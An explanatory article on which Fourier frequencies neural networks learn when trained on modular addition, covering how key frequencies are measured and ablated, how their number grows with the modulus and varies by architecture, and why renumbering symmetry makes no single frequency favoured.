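# Which frequencies neural networks use for modular addition, and why

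## What is a key frequency, and how is it found in a trained network?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. Researchers often use this task to study what happens inside neural networks, because it is small enough for them to inspect every weight and because the networks solve it by turning numbers into waves, a method nobody programmed. If p is an odd prime, there are (p−1)/2 waves to choose from, each with its own frequency. Some networks use all of them, while others use only a handful, which changes each time someone repeats the training from new random weights. Researchers can so far explain only part of this behaviour.

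### The task and the networks

The network receives two tokens, a and b, each a whole number from 0 to p−1, and has to predict (a + b) mod p. There are p² possible pairs, or 12,769 for p = 113, the modulus in the best-known experiments. Experimenters usually train on a random subset of the pairs and test on the rest.

Tokens enter the network in one of two ways. A one-hot input is a vector of length p with a single 1 at the token's position, and the first layer of neurons applies its weights directly to it. A trainable embedding is a learned table that maps each token to a vector, often 128 numbers long, which is the only input to the rest of the network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks both ways and found that adding the table sharply cuts the number of frequencies they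 use, even though looking up a row of a table is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix.

A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron then adds a positive or negative amount to the score of every candidate answer. The p total scores are the logits, and the candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer. Training lowers a loss that is small when the correct answer's logit is much higher than the others.

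Most of these networks train with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The right amount depends heavily on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that one plain network generalised fastest at a decay of 0.001 but could not fit even its training data at 0.002.

Weight decay combined with scarce training data often produces grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy. In one of Manir and Rupa's runs, with p = 97 and a fifth of the pairs used for training, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, but test accuracy did not pass 99% until step 33,000. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues showed that the wave-based solution forms during this delay, before test accuracy jumps. Their networks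 never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Their networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately and used the same method, so the waves can form without grokking.

### Frequencies and circles

Take any list of p numbers with one entry per token, w[0] to w[p−1]. It could be the weights that one neuron attaches to the tokens, or one column of an embedding table. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a constant plus a sum of waves:

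w[t] = α₀ + Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkt/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p−1)/2.

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes over the p tokens. The wave's height is αₖ, and its phase φₖ is how far it is shifted. We find αₖ and φₖ by multiplying each entry w[t] by the complex number e^(−2πikt/p) and adding up the results. The size of that sum, times 2/p, is αₖ, and its angle is φₖ. The sums for all k form the discrete Fourier transform, from which one can always rebuild the original list.

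There are only (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies because the waves have values only at whole-number tokens, where frequencies k and p−k are equivalent. With p = 7, for example, frequency 5 has turned through 5t/7 of a circle at token t, which is t whole turns minus 2t/7. Whole turns make no difference, so frequencies 5 and 2 have the same cosine at every token, and their sines differ only in sign. In the same way, 6 is equivalent to 1 and 4 to 3, which leaves three frequencies. A constant plus a height and a phase for each of the three waves makes seven numbers, as many as are needed to specify a function's values at seven tokens.

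A cosine and a sine of the same frequency k place the tokens on a circle, with token t at the point (cos 2πkt/p, sin 2πkt/p). For p = 7 and k = 1, the tokens sit around the circle in their usual order. For k = 2, each token is two sevenths of a turn past the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. For k = 5, the order is 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, which is the k = 2 order reversed. Each circle takes up only two dimensions, so a 128-dimensional embedding can hold many of them.

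### From circles to answers

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, and the wrap-around comes for free. Nanda and colleagues traced the steps in a one-layer transformer, a network whose attention layer combines information from different input positions. Write ω for 2πk/p. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these together, which yields the cosine and sine of the summed angle through the school identity

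cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights then combine the result with the cosine and sine of ωc for each candidate c. By one more identity of the same kind, frequency k contributes

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

to the score of answer c, up to a constant factor. This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. The contributions of different frequencies add up. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart, a weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

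The case p = 7 is small enough to write out in full. The columns give the distance between c and the correct answer, counted in the shorter direction around the circle of residues mod 7.

| Frequencies in use | 0 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| k = 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
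| all three | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a single frequency, the correct answer already scores highest, but the runner-up scores 0.62. The runner-up differs between frequencies, so adding their scores widens the lead. This matters much more when p is large. In an example from Nanda and colleagues with p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14 alone, almost tying with the correct answer, but −0.990 on frequency 35.

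In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks use a variant of this rule, in which each frequency's contribution is multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. The contribution still peaks at the correct answer, but it shrinks as a and b get farther apart on the circle and is almost zero when they are on nearly opposite sides.

### Reading the key frequencies off a network

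A key frequency has large weight in the trained network, and the network's correct answers depend on it. To measure this weight, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, apply the Fourier transform to every column of the embedding and add up the squared magnitudes at frequency k. They call the total the Fourier signal of k. In a trained network of the kind they study, a few frequencies have large signals and the rest have almost none.

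However, a frequency can stand out in the embedding and still play little part in the rest of the network. At p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and six of them stood out in the embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network, but only five played a significant part in later layers. The researchers therefore also examined the neuron-to-logit map at the other end of the network, a matrix whose entries give how much each neuron's activity raises each answer's score. A Fourier transform over the answers showed the same five frequencies and almost nothing else. An approximation of the map built from those five alone differed from it by less than 0.55% of its size.

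The second test is ablation, which means deleting part of the computation and measuring how much worse the network performs. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the logits over both inputs, set the components at one frequency to zero, and recomputed the loss. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss markedly, and deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components had been slightly hurting performance. They repeated the test on four networks trained from other seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). Deleting all the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

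A different experiment shows why loss was a good measure to use. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its tokens one after another, and found the same six frequencies in its embedding, hidden states and output weights. Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%, so this test would not identify any of the six as important. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% after two deletions, but fell to 87.3% after three, then 28.3%, 6.2% and 0.9%, which is chance. Accuracy drops only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, and five remaining frequencies are almost always enough to prevent that. Loss rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks. A test that measures accuracy therefore needs to delete several frequencies together.

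Zhong and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping some circles and deleting the rest, in a transformer with its attention held constant at p = 59. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and three together gave 91.4%. Three other circles were clearly visible in the embedding but gave only 16.7% on their own, so a circle in the embedding is only a candidate for a key frequency.

The number of key frequencies in a network depends partly on the cutoff the researcher chooses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one-hot inputs and two hidden layers at p = 31, ranked the 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer, and kept only the strongest. Keeping four frequencies gave 57% test accuracy, six gave 86%, eight 97% and ten 100%. Six frequencies drawn at random gave only 40%, so the ranking does identify frequencies that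 matter more. But accuracy rises smoothly as frequencies are added, with no obvious point at which the key frequencies end. Sager and colleagues count the frequencies needed to recover 95% of full accuracy, which is 6.7 on average. Requiring 100% would have given about ten. Nanda and colleagues take the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in the neuron-to-logit map. This requires judgement, but the choice is easy when the spectrum is as clean as theirs.

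Fixing the number of key frequencies in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the same number can capture nearly all of one network's embedding and miss much of another's. Manir and Rupa report the share of the embedding's Fourier energy (its total squared size) that lies in the top five components. It was 98.5% for a transformer and about 75% for two networks without attention, with one run of each. The transformer's top five also include k = 0, the constant term, which isn't a wave, so by the usual definition the transformer has four key frequencies.

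The choice of matrix can matter just as much. Nanda and colleagues trained some transformers with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. The embeddings of these networks had no clean set of peaks, but each neuron-to-logit map still gave five to nine key frequencies. Every reasonable method gives the same list, give or take one frequency, when a network's spectrum is sharply concentrated, but when the spectrum is more even, the count depends heavily on the threshold and matrix used and is hard to interpret without knowing both.

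### One neuron's frequency and the network's set

Individual neurons also have frequencies, and papers often conflate the frequency of a single neuron with the set used by the whole network. In a network with one-hot inputs, a neuron's frequency is the k at which its input weights have the most power. McCracken and colleagues use a version that also works with an embedding. They take the Fourier transform of the neuron's total input, before the nonlinear function, as the tokens vary. Collecting the distinct frequencies across all neurons then gives the network's set.

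Networks whose neurons each respond mainly to one frequency can differ widely in how many frequencies they use overall. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 neurons with one-hot inputs at p = 23. Every neuron ended on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports the same pattern for sums of four numbers modulo 47, with 2,944 neurons and all 23 frequencies present. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues also had 512 neurons, and for 433 of them a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in their activity, but its neurons shared just five of the 56 frequencies.

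Each neuron strongly tends to have a single frequency, but there are exceptions. McCracken and colleagues saw weaker secondary frequencies in the neurons of narrow networks, which faded as they made the layers wider. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs starting weights from which a lone neuron gets stuck with the same input weight on every token except one. The spectrum of these weights is flat, so each frequency has a share of 2/(p−1). The construction extends to a set of starting weights with positive probability, so a random start can also fail to align.

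Whatever pushes a neuron towards one frequency cannot, by itself, explain why hundreds of neurons end up on the same five. As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 433 neurons in that transformer had been assigned a frequency independently and uniformly at random from the 56 available. The expected number of unused frequencies would be 56 × (55/56)⁴³³, or about 0.02. The actual number was 51. The neurons do, however, share an embedding. A neuron's response to a token can contain frequency k only if the embedding contains it, so a frequency that disappears from the embedding also disappears from every neuron's response.

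## How many frequencies do trained networks use, and which ones?

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had four attention heads and was trained on 30% of the pairs at p = 113. Its five key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding also contains a sixth frequency, which later layers hardly use. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) identify it as 31 in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*.

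### The transformers of Nanda and colleagues

Training a network with the same settings but a different seed gives a different set of key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings and different seeds, then varied the share of pairs in the training data, the number of layers and the modulus. In the table, each pair of braces holds the key frequencies of one network.

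| Transformer | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| One layer, p = 113, 30% of pairs, five seeds | {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} {2, 9, 19, 31} {40, 44, 53} {31, 45, 49, 52} {17, 32, 42, 51} |
| One layer, p = 113, 40% to 90% of pairs in steps of 10% | {17, 43, 49, 55} {2, 17, 31, 41, 44} {2, 23, 34, 51} {14, 15, 26} {38, 41} {3, 26, 34, 43} |
| Two layers, p = 113, five runs | {14, 18, 29} {7, 12, 35, 49} {4, 9, 28} {4, 5, 15, 54} {3, 4, 13, 30, 38} |
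| One layer, p = 53, five runs | {6, 9, 16, 21} {4, 13, 16} {13, 22, 23} {3, 14, 15} {10, 14, 22} |
| One layer, p = 109, five runs | {6, 7, 22, 25} {8, 14, 29, 32, 41} {13, 23, 39, 45} {8, 13, 32, 41} {29, 37, 38, 49} |

These 26 networks have between two and five key frequencies each, and 3.8 on average. More training data doesn't clearly raise or lower the number, though there is only one run at each training share above 30%. The count is least certain for the network with two frequencies, which was trained on 80% of the pairs. A sum of cosines at those frequencies explains only 64% of the variation in its logits, compared with 91% to 99% for the other five networks in that row. It still gets more than 99.95% of test pairs right, so something beyond those two cosines probably contributes to its logits.

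No two sets in the table are the same, but some overlap. Frequency 42 appears in both the main network and one of the four repeats. Some overlap is expected by chance, since two networks that draw m and m′ frequencies at random from N share mm′/N on average. Adding this up over every pair of networks in the first row gives 2.8 expected matches, and there are 3. At p = 53, 3.9 are expected and there are 4. The largest surplus is at p = 109, with 3.3 expected and 5 observed, mostly because two of the five networks share 8, 32 and 41. By chance, roughly one in a hundred such groups of five would contain a pair sharing three or more frequencies. With this many networks to compare, one such pair is only weak evidence that the overlap isn't due to chance.

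Fuentes and colleagues have since trained the one-layer design on six new seeds at p = 113. They list the five strongest frequencies in each embedding:

- {3, 6, 23, 35, 39}
- {6, 7, 15, 27, 38}
- {9, 18, 27, 53, 55}
- {11, 25, 32, 40, 49}
- {9, 34, 37, 38, 55}
- {7, 11, 35, 41, 43}

Five frequencies were selected for each network, so the five is not a measurement of how many each network uses, and some of the thirty entries may matter as little as frequency 31 does in the original network. The sets show that the frequencies change with the seed. Summed over all pairs of networks, there are 8 shared frequencies, compared with 6.7 expected from random draws.

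### Do the lists leave anything out?

Ablation suggests that the short lists of key frequencies for the main network and its four repeats are complete. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the logits of the four repeats, test loss fell by 70% to 74%, much as it had in the main network. If an important frequency had been missing from a list, this deletion would have raised the loss.

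The frequencies a network uses are not equally important. In the repeat that uses only 40, 44 and 53, the cosine for 44 enters the logits with about 3.6 times the amplitude of the cosine for 40. The amplitudes in the main network are more even, with the largest about 1.6 times the smallest. The two networks reach nearly the same test loss, but the three-frequency network has fewer cosines to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Each of its cosines is larger, and their amplitudes add up to 2.3 times the main network's total.

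The neurons don't divide evenly among the frequencies either. In the main network, 433 neurons each respond mostly to a single frequency. An equal split would give each frequency about 87 of them, but frequency 14 has 44.

Networks trained with dropout had more key frequencies. At p = 113, three networks trained with 20% of neurons turned off at a time had nine, eight and eight, and three trained with 50% off had six, five and seven. The networks with 20% dropout had slightly lower test accuracy, about 99.6%, and cosines at their key frequencies explained less than 75% of the variation in their logits, so their counts are rougher than those in the table.

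### How the count grows with the modulus

There are 26 available frequencies at p = 53 and 54 at p = 109, but the average number in use rises only from 3.2 to 4.2. The two cases aren't perfectly comparable, because Nanda and colleagues had to use five times as much weight decay at p = 53 to get any generalisation. But McCracken and colleagues found the same slow growth over a far wider range of p.

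The experiments covered multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have layers of neurons but no attention, and transformers with either learned or constant attention. The MLPs were trained at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and the transformers at moduli from 7 to 4,013. Some of the moduli were prime and others composite. For all three types of network, a logarithmic curve fits the average number of frequencies very closely. On such a curve, each doubling of the modulus adds the same amount to the count, while the number of available frequencies doubles.

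At moduli 89 and 91, McCracken and colleagues found about 4.5 frequencies per network, which is also about the natural logarithm of either number. In a much larger experiment, they trained MLPs from 100,000 seeds at modulus 91 and found roughly 450,000 frequencies in total, again about 4.5 per network. If the count stayed equal to the natural logarithm at larger moduli, a network at modulus 4,999 would use about 8.5 of the 2,499 available frequencies.

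Other settings changed along with the modulus in these curves. For the MLPs, McCracken and colleagues lowered the weight decay from 0.005 at the smallest moduli to 0.0000005 at the largest, and reduced the learning rate a hundredfold. They also gave each MLP eight neurons per unit of modulus, so the networks at large moduli were much wider. In separate runs with between 128 and about 8,200 neurons, wider networks tended to learn fewer frequencies, for reasons that McCracken and colleagues say they don't fully understand. The slope of the fitted curves might therefore well be different if only the modulus changed. The logarithmic growth itself looks more robust, because it held at each width they tried, both with small batches of training pairs and with the whole training set at once.

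Depth has a smaller effect. McCracken and colleagues compared networks with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and deeper networks used slightly fewer frequencies at almost every setting. The deeper networks also had lower loss and larger margins.

In about a quarter of the MLPs at modulus 91, the frequencies are hard to count because a few neurons respond to several related frequencies at once. In one such network, three groups of neurons have frequencies 35, 25 and 8. A fourth group has only four neurons, whose inputs mix 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, with 42 the strongest. Deleting these four neurons barely changes accuracy. The network has three, four or more frequencies depending on how one treats them, and these differences are large relative to the average count of 4.5.

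Other work at moduli in this range gives similar numbers. For instance, three to five circles survived in the networks that Ding and colleagues followed through training at p = 59.

### Recurrent networks

Rangamani's recurrent network uses the frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. It has a trainable embedding and a hidden state of 256 numbers. Rangamani trained it on 30% of the pairs at p = 113, the same share and modulus as for the main transformer, and also trained networks on 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the pairs. Across all these runs, the networks used six to eight frequencies.

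Rangamani checked the number of frequencies using a singular value decomposition, without starting from a Fourier transform. This decomposition splits a weight matrix into components ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the strongest 12 components of the embedding was just enough for 100% accuracy, and the same was true of the output weights. Six frequencies should need 12 components, since each frequency's circle takes up two dimensions. In the output weights, the components fall into six pairs, each dominated by one of the six frequencies. In the other runs, the number of important components was also always twice the number of frequencies.

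Frequency 20, the weakest of the six, is only just necessary by this standard, because the network still answers 99.8% of pairs correctly without it. A slightly looser accuracy requirement would have given a count of five.

Rangamani's recurrent networks use six to eight frequencies, more than the three to five in Nanda and colleagues' transformers at the same p and the same share of the data. It's too early to attribute the difference to the recurrent design, because Rangamani also used a learning rate ten times higher, a weight decay of 0.00005 instead of 1, and a different nonlinear function in the hidden layer. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time between the two architectures.

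### One-hot inputs with two hidden layers

All the networks discussed so far have a trainable embedding, whereas those of Sager and colleagues take one-hot inputs. At p = 31, these networks need an average of 6.7 of their 15 frequencies to reach 95% of their full accuracy. They have 256 neurons in each hidden layer and were trained on 60% of the 961 pairs.

Sager and colleagues also ran the reverse ablation, removing the strongest frequencies and keeping the rest. The figures are averages over five seeds, and guessing would give about 3% accuracy.

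| Frequencies removed | Accuracy without the strongest | Accuracy without a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 19% | 62% |
| 8 | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 2% | 27% |

The strongest frequencies clearly matter most, but the network also needs the others. Removing six at random, which usually takes out both strong and weak ones, lowers accuracy by more than a third. In the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, most random selections of six would miss the key frequencies and do no harm. The individual neurons at p = 31 are also less concentrated on a single frequency. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency holds about two thirds of the power in its input weights, so many neurons have substantial power at other frequencies.

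The training method changes the number of frequencies even when the task and architecture stay the same. Sager and colleagues trained some networks by deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the correction it receives. These networks needed 9.3 frequencies to reach the 95% mark, compared with 6.7 under ordinary training.

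A smaller intervention had a similar effect. Sager and colleagues kept ordinary training but rescaled the learning signal so that it was the same size for every neuron in the first layer. Keeping only the strongest six frequencies then gave 69% accuracy instead of 86%, and keeping the strongest ten gave 93% instead of 100%. The network still relied most on its leading frequencies, but it spread its reliance over more frequencies.

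### Networks that use every frequency

Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer use every frequency. In the network of He and colleagues at p = 23, the 11 frequencies have about 47 neurons each on average. The neurons have nearly equal weights, so no frequency is represented only by a few weak neurons. He and colleagues report the same behaviour at other moduli, provided the network is wide enough and trains properly.

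Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, had also found that the neurons spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies at p = 71, as their theorem about the largest possible margin predicts.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on 90% of the pairs, at moduli 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned every available frequency, which means 29 to 33 depending on the modulus. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, they learned far fewer. These results make it unlikely that the network of He and colleagues learned all 11 of its frequencies just because it had 512 neurons to cover them, or because it trained on all 529 pairs.

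Width alone doesn't explain the difference between the two outcomes either, since the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues has the same number of neurons as the network of He and colleagues.

### The counts side by side

One-hot networks with a single hidden layer use all the available frequencies at every modulus in the table below. Networks with a trainable embedding use only a handful. That number grows slowly with the modulus, so its share of the available frequencies shrinks. The two-layer one-hot networks at p = 31 use a little under half. The counting methods differ between rows, so a difference of one or two frequencies means little.

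| Network | Modulus | Frequencies available | Frequencies used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 53 | 26 | 3–4 | Nanda and colleagues |
| One-layer transformer | 109 | 54 | 4–5 | Nanda and colleagues |
| One-layer transformer | 113 | 56 | 2–5 | Nanda and colleagues |
| One-layer transformer with dropout | 113 | 56 | 5–9 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Two-layer transformer | 113 | 56 | 3–5 | Nanda and colleagues |
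| Recurrent network with embedding | 113 | 56 | 6–8 | Rangamani |
| MLP with embedding | 91 | 45 | about 4.5 on average | McCracken and colleagues |
| One-hot MLP, two hidden layers | 31 | 15 | 6.7 on average | Sager and colleagues |
| One-hot MLP, one hidden layer | 23 | 11 | 11 | He and colleagues |
| One-hot MLP, one hidden layer | 59–66 | 29–33 | all | McCracken and colleagues |
| One-hot MLP, one hidden layer | 71 | 35 | 35 | Morwani and colleagues |

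## Is any frequency favoured over the others?

A network trained from a new seed usually has a new set of key frequencies. If the modulus is prime and nothing in the training set-up depends on how the tokens are numbered, a symmetry of addition prevents any frequency from being more common than the others across seeds. Slow waves therefore turn up no more often than fast ones, even though neural networks often learn smooth functions before jagged ones.

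### Renumbering the tokens

As the forum post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo* points out, a one-hot input only marks a position, so the network never receives 14 or 35 as a quantity. Token 14 is no closer to token 15 than to token 90 until training places them near each other. The same is true of a trainable embedding with random starting rows. A wave of frequency 1 looks smooth to us because we read the tokens in numerical order, which the input doesn't encode.

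Any renumbering that preserves the addition table therefore gives the network the same problem. For any whole number u from 1 to p−1, replacing every token t with ut mod p, in both the inputs and the answers, is such a renumbering. No two tokens get the same new number, because p is prime, and correct sums stay correct, because ua + ub = u(a + b). For example, with p = 7 and u = 3, the tokens 0 to 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. The sum 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true modulo 7.

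We can build a second network from a trained one by giving each token t the weights that token ut had in the first. A list of weights that followed cos(2πkt/p) now follows cos(2πkut/p), a wave of frequency uk. The second network has the same accuracy, loss and margin as the first over the full addition table. With p = 7 and u = 3, frequency 1 becomes 3, frequency 3 becomes 9, which is equivalent to 2, and frequency 2 becomes 6, which is equivalent to 1.

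For any two frequencies, some u turns the first into the second. At p = 113, for example, u = 59 turns frequency 14 into 35. The same u turns the full set of frequencies used by Nanda and colleagues' main transformer, {14, 35, 41, 42, 52}, into {8, 17, 31, 35, 46}.

The usual training setup is as likely to produce the second network as the first. Experimenters usually draw every token's starting weights independently from the same distribution, so any starting network is as probable as its renumbered copy. The same is true of a training set drawn at random from all pairs. The usual optimisers and weight decay also apply the same rule to every token's weights. A run that starts from the renumbered weights and uses the renumbered data therefore goes through renumbered versions of the same steps and ends at the renumbered network.

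A run is therefore as likely to end with frequency k as with frequency uk. This holds for every u, so all (p−1)/2 frequencies are equally likely before the seed is chosen. A network that keeps four of the 56 frequencies at p = 113 has a one in 14 chance of keeping any particular one. Within a single run, the random starting weights largely determine which frequencies the network keeps.

McCracken and colleagues use the same renumbering to compare neurons. One of their MLPs at modulus 59 has a neuron with frequency 14. Since 14 × 38 is one more than a multiple of 59, tokens that are 38 apart are neighbours on this neuron's circle. In that order, the neuron's inputs trace a single smooth wave of frequency 1. Neurons from two kinds of transformer look much the same after their own renumberings, so their original graphs differed mostly in labelling.

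### The symmetry does not cover sets

Renumbering multiplies every frequency in a set by the same u, so it can't change the ratio between two of them. It can turn the pair {1, 2} into {3, 6} or {10, 20}, but at p = 59 no u turns it into {1, 3}. The 406 possible pairs of frequencies at p = 59 fall into 14 families of 29. All pairs within a family are equally likely to occur, but one family may be much more common than another.

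No single frequency is better than the others, but some sets of frequencies work better than other sets. Among the 100,000 MLPs that McCracken and colleagues trained at modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have frequency 1 or 4, and those with frequency 7 were less likely to have 14. Two frequencies in the ratio 1 to 2 work less well together than most pairs because they give high scores to some of the same wrong answers. If a wrong answer lies almost a whole number of turns from the right one on the circle of frequency k, it also does on the circle of frequency 2k.

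The frequency lists in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) seem at first to show the opposite. The paper studies MLPs with trainable embeddings and 128 neurons, and lists between 10 and 15 frequencies for each of four networks at modulus 113. Many of these are doubles of others on the same list. In the second network, the first five frequencies to appear were 7, 22, 25, 24 and 36, and the last five on the list are their doubles, 14, 44, 50, 48 and 41 (frequency 72 is equivalent to 113 − 72 = 41). One network at modulus 118 has twelve frequencies, and the last six are the doubles of the first six.

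The doubles are most likely by-products of the ReLU. When a wave passes through a ReLU, the output contains weaker waves at multiples of the original frequency. Chughtai and colleagues count any frequency whose similarity to the logits exceeds 0.005, a very low threshold. McCracken and colleagues count the frequencies of the neurons' inputs, where these by-products don't appear. Without the doubles, the second network has six frequencies instead of eleven, which is much closer to the number in the other networks with trainable embeddings.

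### Counts over many runs

At modulus 59, McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in 500 networks of each of three types: MLPs with a trainable embedding, transformers with constant attention and transformers with learned attention. They don't single out any of the 29 frequencies as a favourite, though they do at modulus 66. Only a fairly strong preference would stand out in these counts. If each network has about four frequencies and none is favoured, any given frequency should appear in about 70 of the 500 networks, give or take 8 by chance.

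Their run of 100,000 seeds at modulus 89 is far more sensitive. Its histogram is flat, with each of the 44 frequencies appearing about 10,000 times. Chance would typically shift each count by only about 100, so even a 5% preference for some frequency would be clearly visible.

The published lists for transformers at p = 113 also show no preference for low frequencies. Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of 16 such networks trained without dropout, and Chughtai and colleagues list those of four more: {16, 30, 56}, {43, 49, 52, 53}, {19, 25, 33, 56} and {11, 12, 18}. The 20 networks have 75 key frequencies in total, with 34 in the lower half of the range, from 1 to 28, and 41 in the upper half. An even split would give 37.5 each, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

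Chughtai and colleagues also studied a task without this symmetry. The network receives two permutations of five objects and predicts the result of performing one after the other. This task has irreducible representations in place of frequencies. These are basic ways of writing each permutation as a matrix, so that performing one permutation after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, with one representation per frequency. For permutations of five objects, the representations have different sizes, and no renumbering that preserves the task turns one into another.

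Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 MLPs on this task from different seeds. The networks learned different representations, but with very uneven odds:

| Representation | Dimension | How often the 50 networks learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | among the two most common |
| Standard times sign | 4 | less often |
| Two five-dimensional ones | 5 | less often, about as often as standard times sign |
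| Six-dimensional | 6 | never |

Dimension explains only part of this. The standard representation and its product with the sign representation have the same dimension, and the product performs better for a given total size of the weights, but the networks learned it less often. The reason is unclear.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained eight networks on the 60 even permutations of five objects, which allow a small check of the symmetry argument. A renumbering does swap two of the representations in that task, both three-dimensional, so they should be equally common. One appears in seven of the eight networks and the other in six.

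### Composite moduli

If the modulus n is not prime, multiplying by u is a valid renumbering only when u and n have no common factor. If they do have one, several tokens get the same new number. The valid renumberings never change the largest factor that a frequency shares with n, so the frequencies fall into separate families. There are seven families at n = 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11:

| Frequencies | Largest factor shared with 66 | Places on the circle | Tokens at each place |
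|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | 1 | 66 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 2 | 33 | 2 |
| 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| 22 | 22 | 3 | 22 |
| 33 | 33 | 2 | 33 |

Frequencies in the same row still have equal chances, but the symmetry gives no reason for different rows to match.

The rows differ because some waves put several tokens in the same place. A wave of frequency 11 advances 11/66, or one sixth, of a turn per token, so it returns to its starting point after six tokens. Tokens 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 therefore share one point. They form a coset, a set whose members differ by multiples of a fixed divisor of n. Frequency 11 has six cosets of 11 tokens each. It is enough to determine the sum modulo 6 exactly, but not to distinguish between members of a coset. Frequency 33 has only two cosets,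 the even and the odd tokens.

At modulus 66, a network could in principle solve the task with cosets. Frequency 33 gives the sum modulo 2, frequency 22 gives it modulo 3, and frequency 6 gives it modulo 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these three remainders determine the sum modulo 66. At the prime modulus 67, no two tokens share a place on the circle, but frequency 11 puts some of them close together. Tokens six apart sit 1/67 of a turn from each other, so 0, 6 and 12 form a tight cluster. McCracken and colleagues call such a cluster an approximate coset.

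McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks with one or four hidden layers at modulus 66. All the architectures learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than other frequencies. Some of the frequencies with exact cosets were also more common than others. However, the networks did not carry out the full remainder scheme. In early experiments with composite moduli, the researchers often found a single frequency that divides the modulus, alongside others that have no exact cosets.

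At modulus 91 (7 × 13), the preference disappears. Six of the 45 frequencies are multiples of 7 and three are multiples of 13, so all nine have exact cosets. Across 100,000 seeds, the histogram of frequencies is as flat as the one at the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues take this as evidence that networks learn the same kind of solution for prime and composite moduli. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their result at modulus 66.

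The two results could both hold if exact cosets help only when there are very few of them. At modulus 66, the waves for frequencies 22 and 33 have only three and two places, and networks that learned either frequency used far fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies. Frequency 12, whose wave has 11 places, needed as many neurons as usual. At modulus 91, every wave has at least seven places, so exact cosets may help little.

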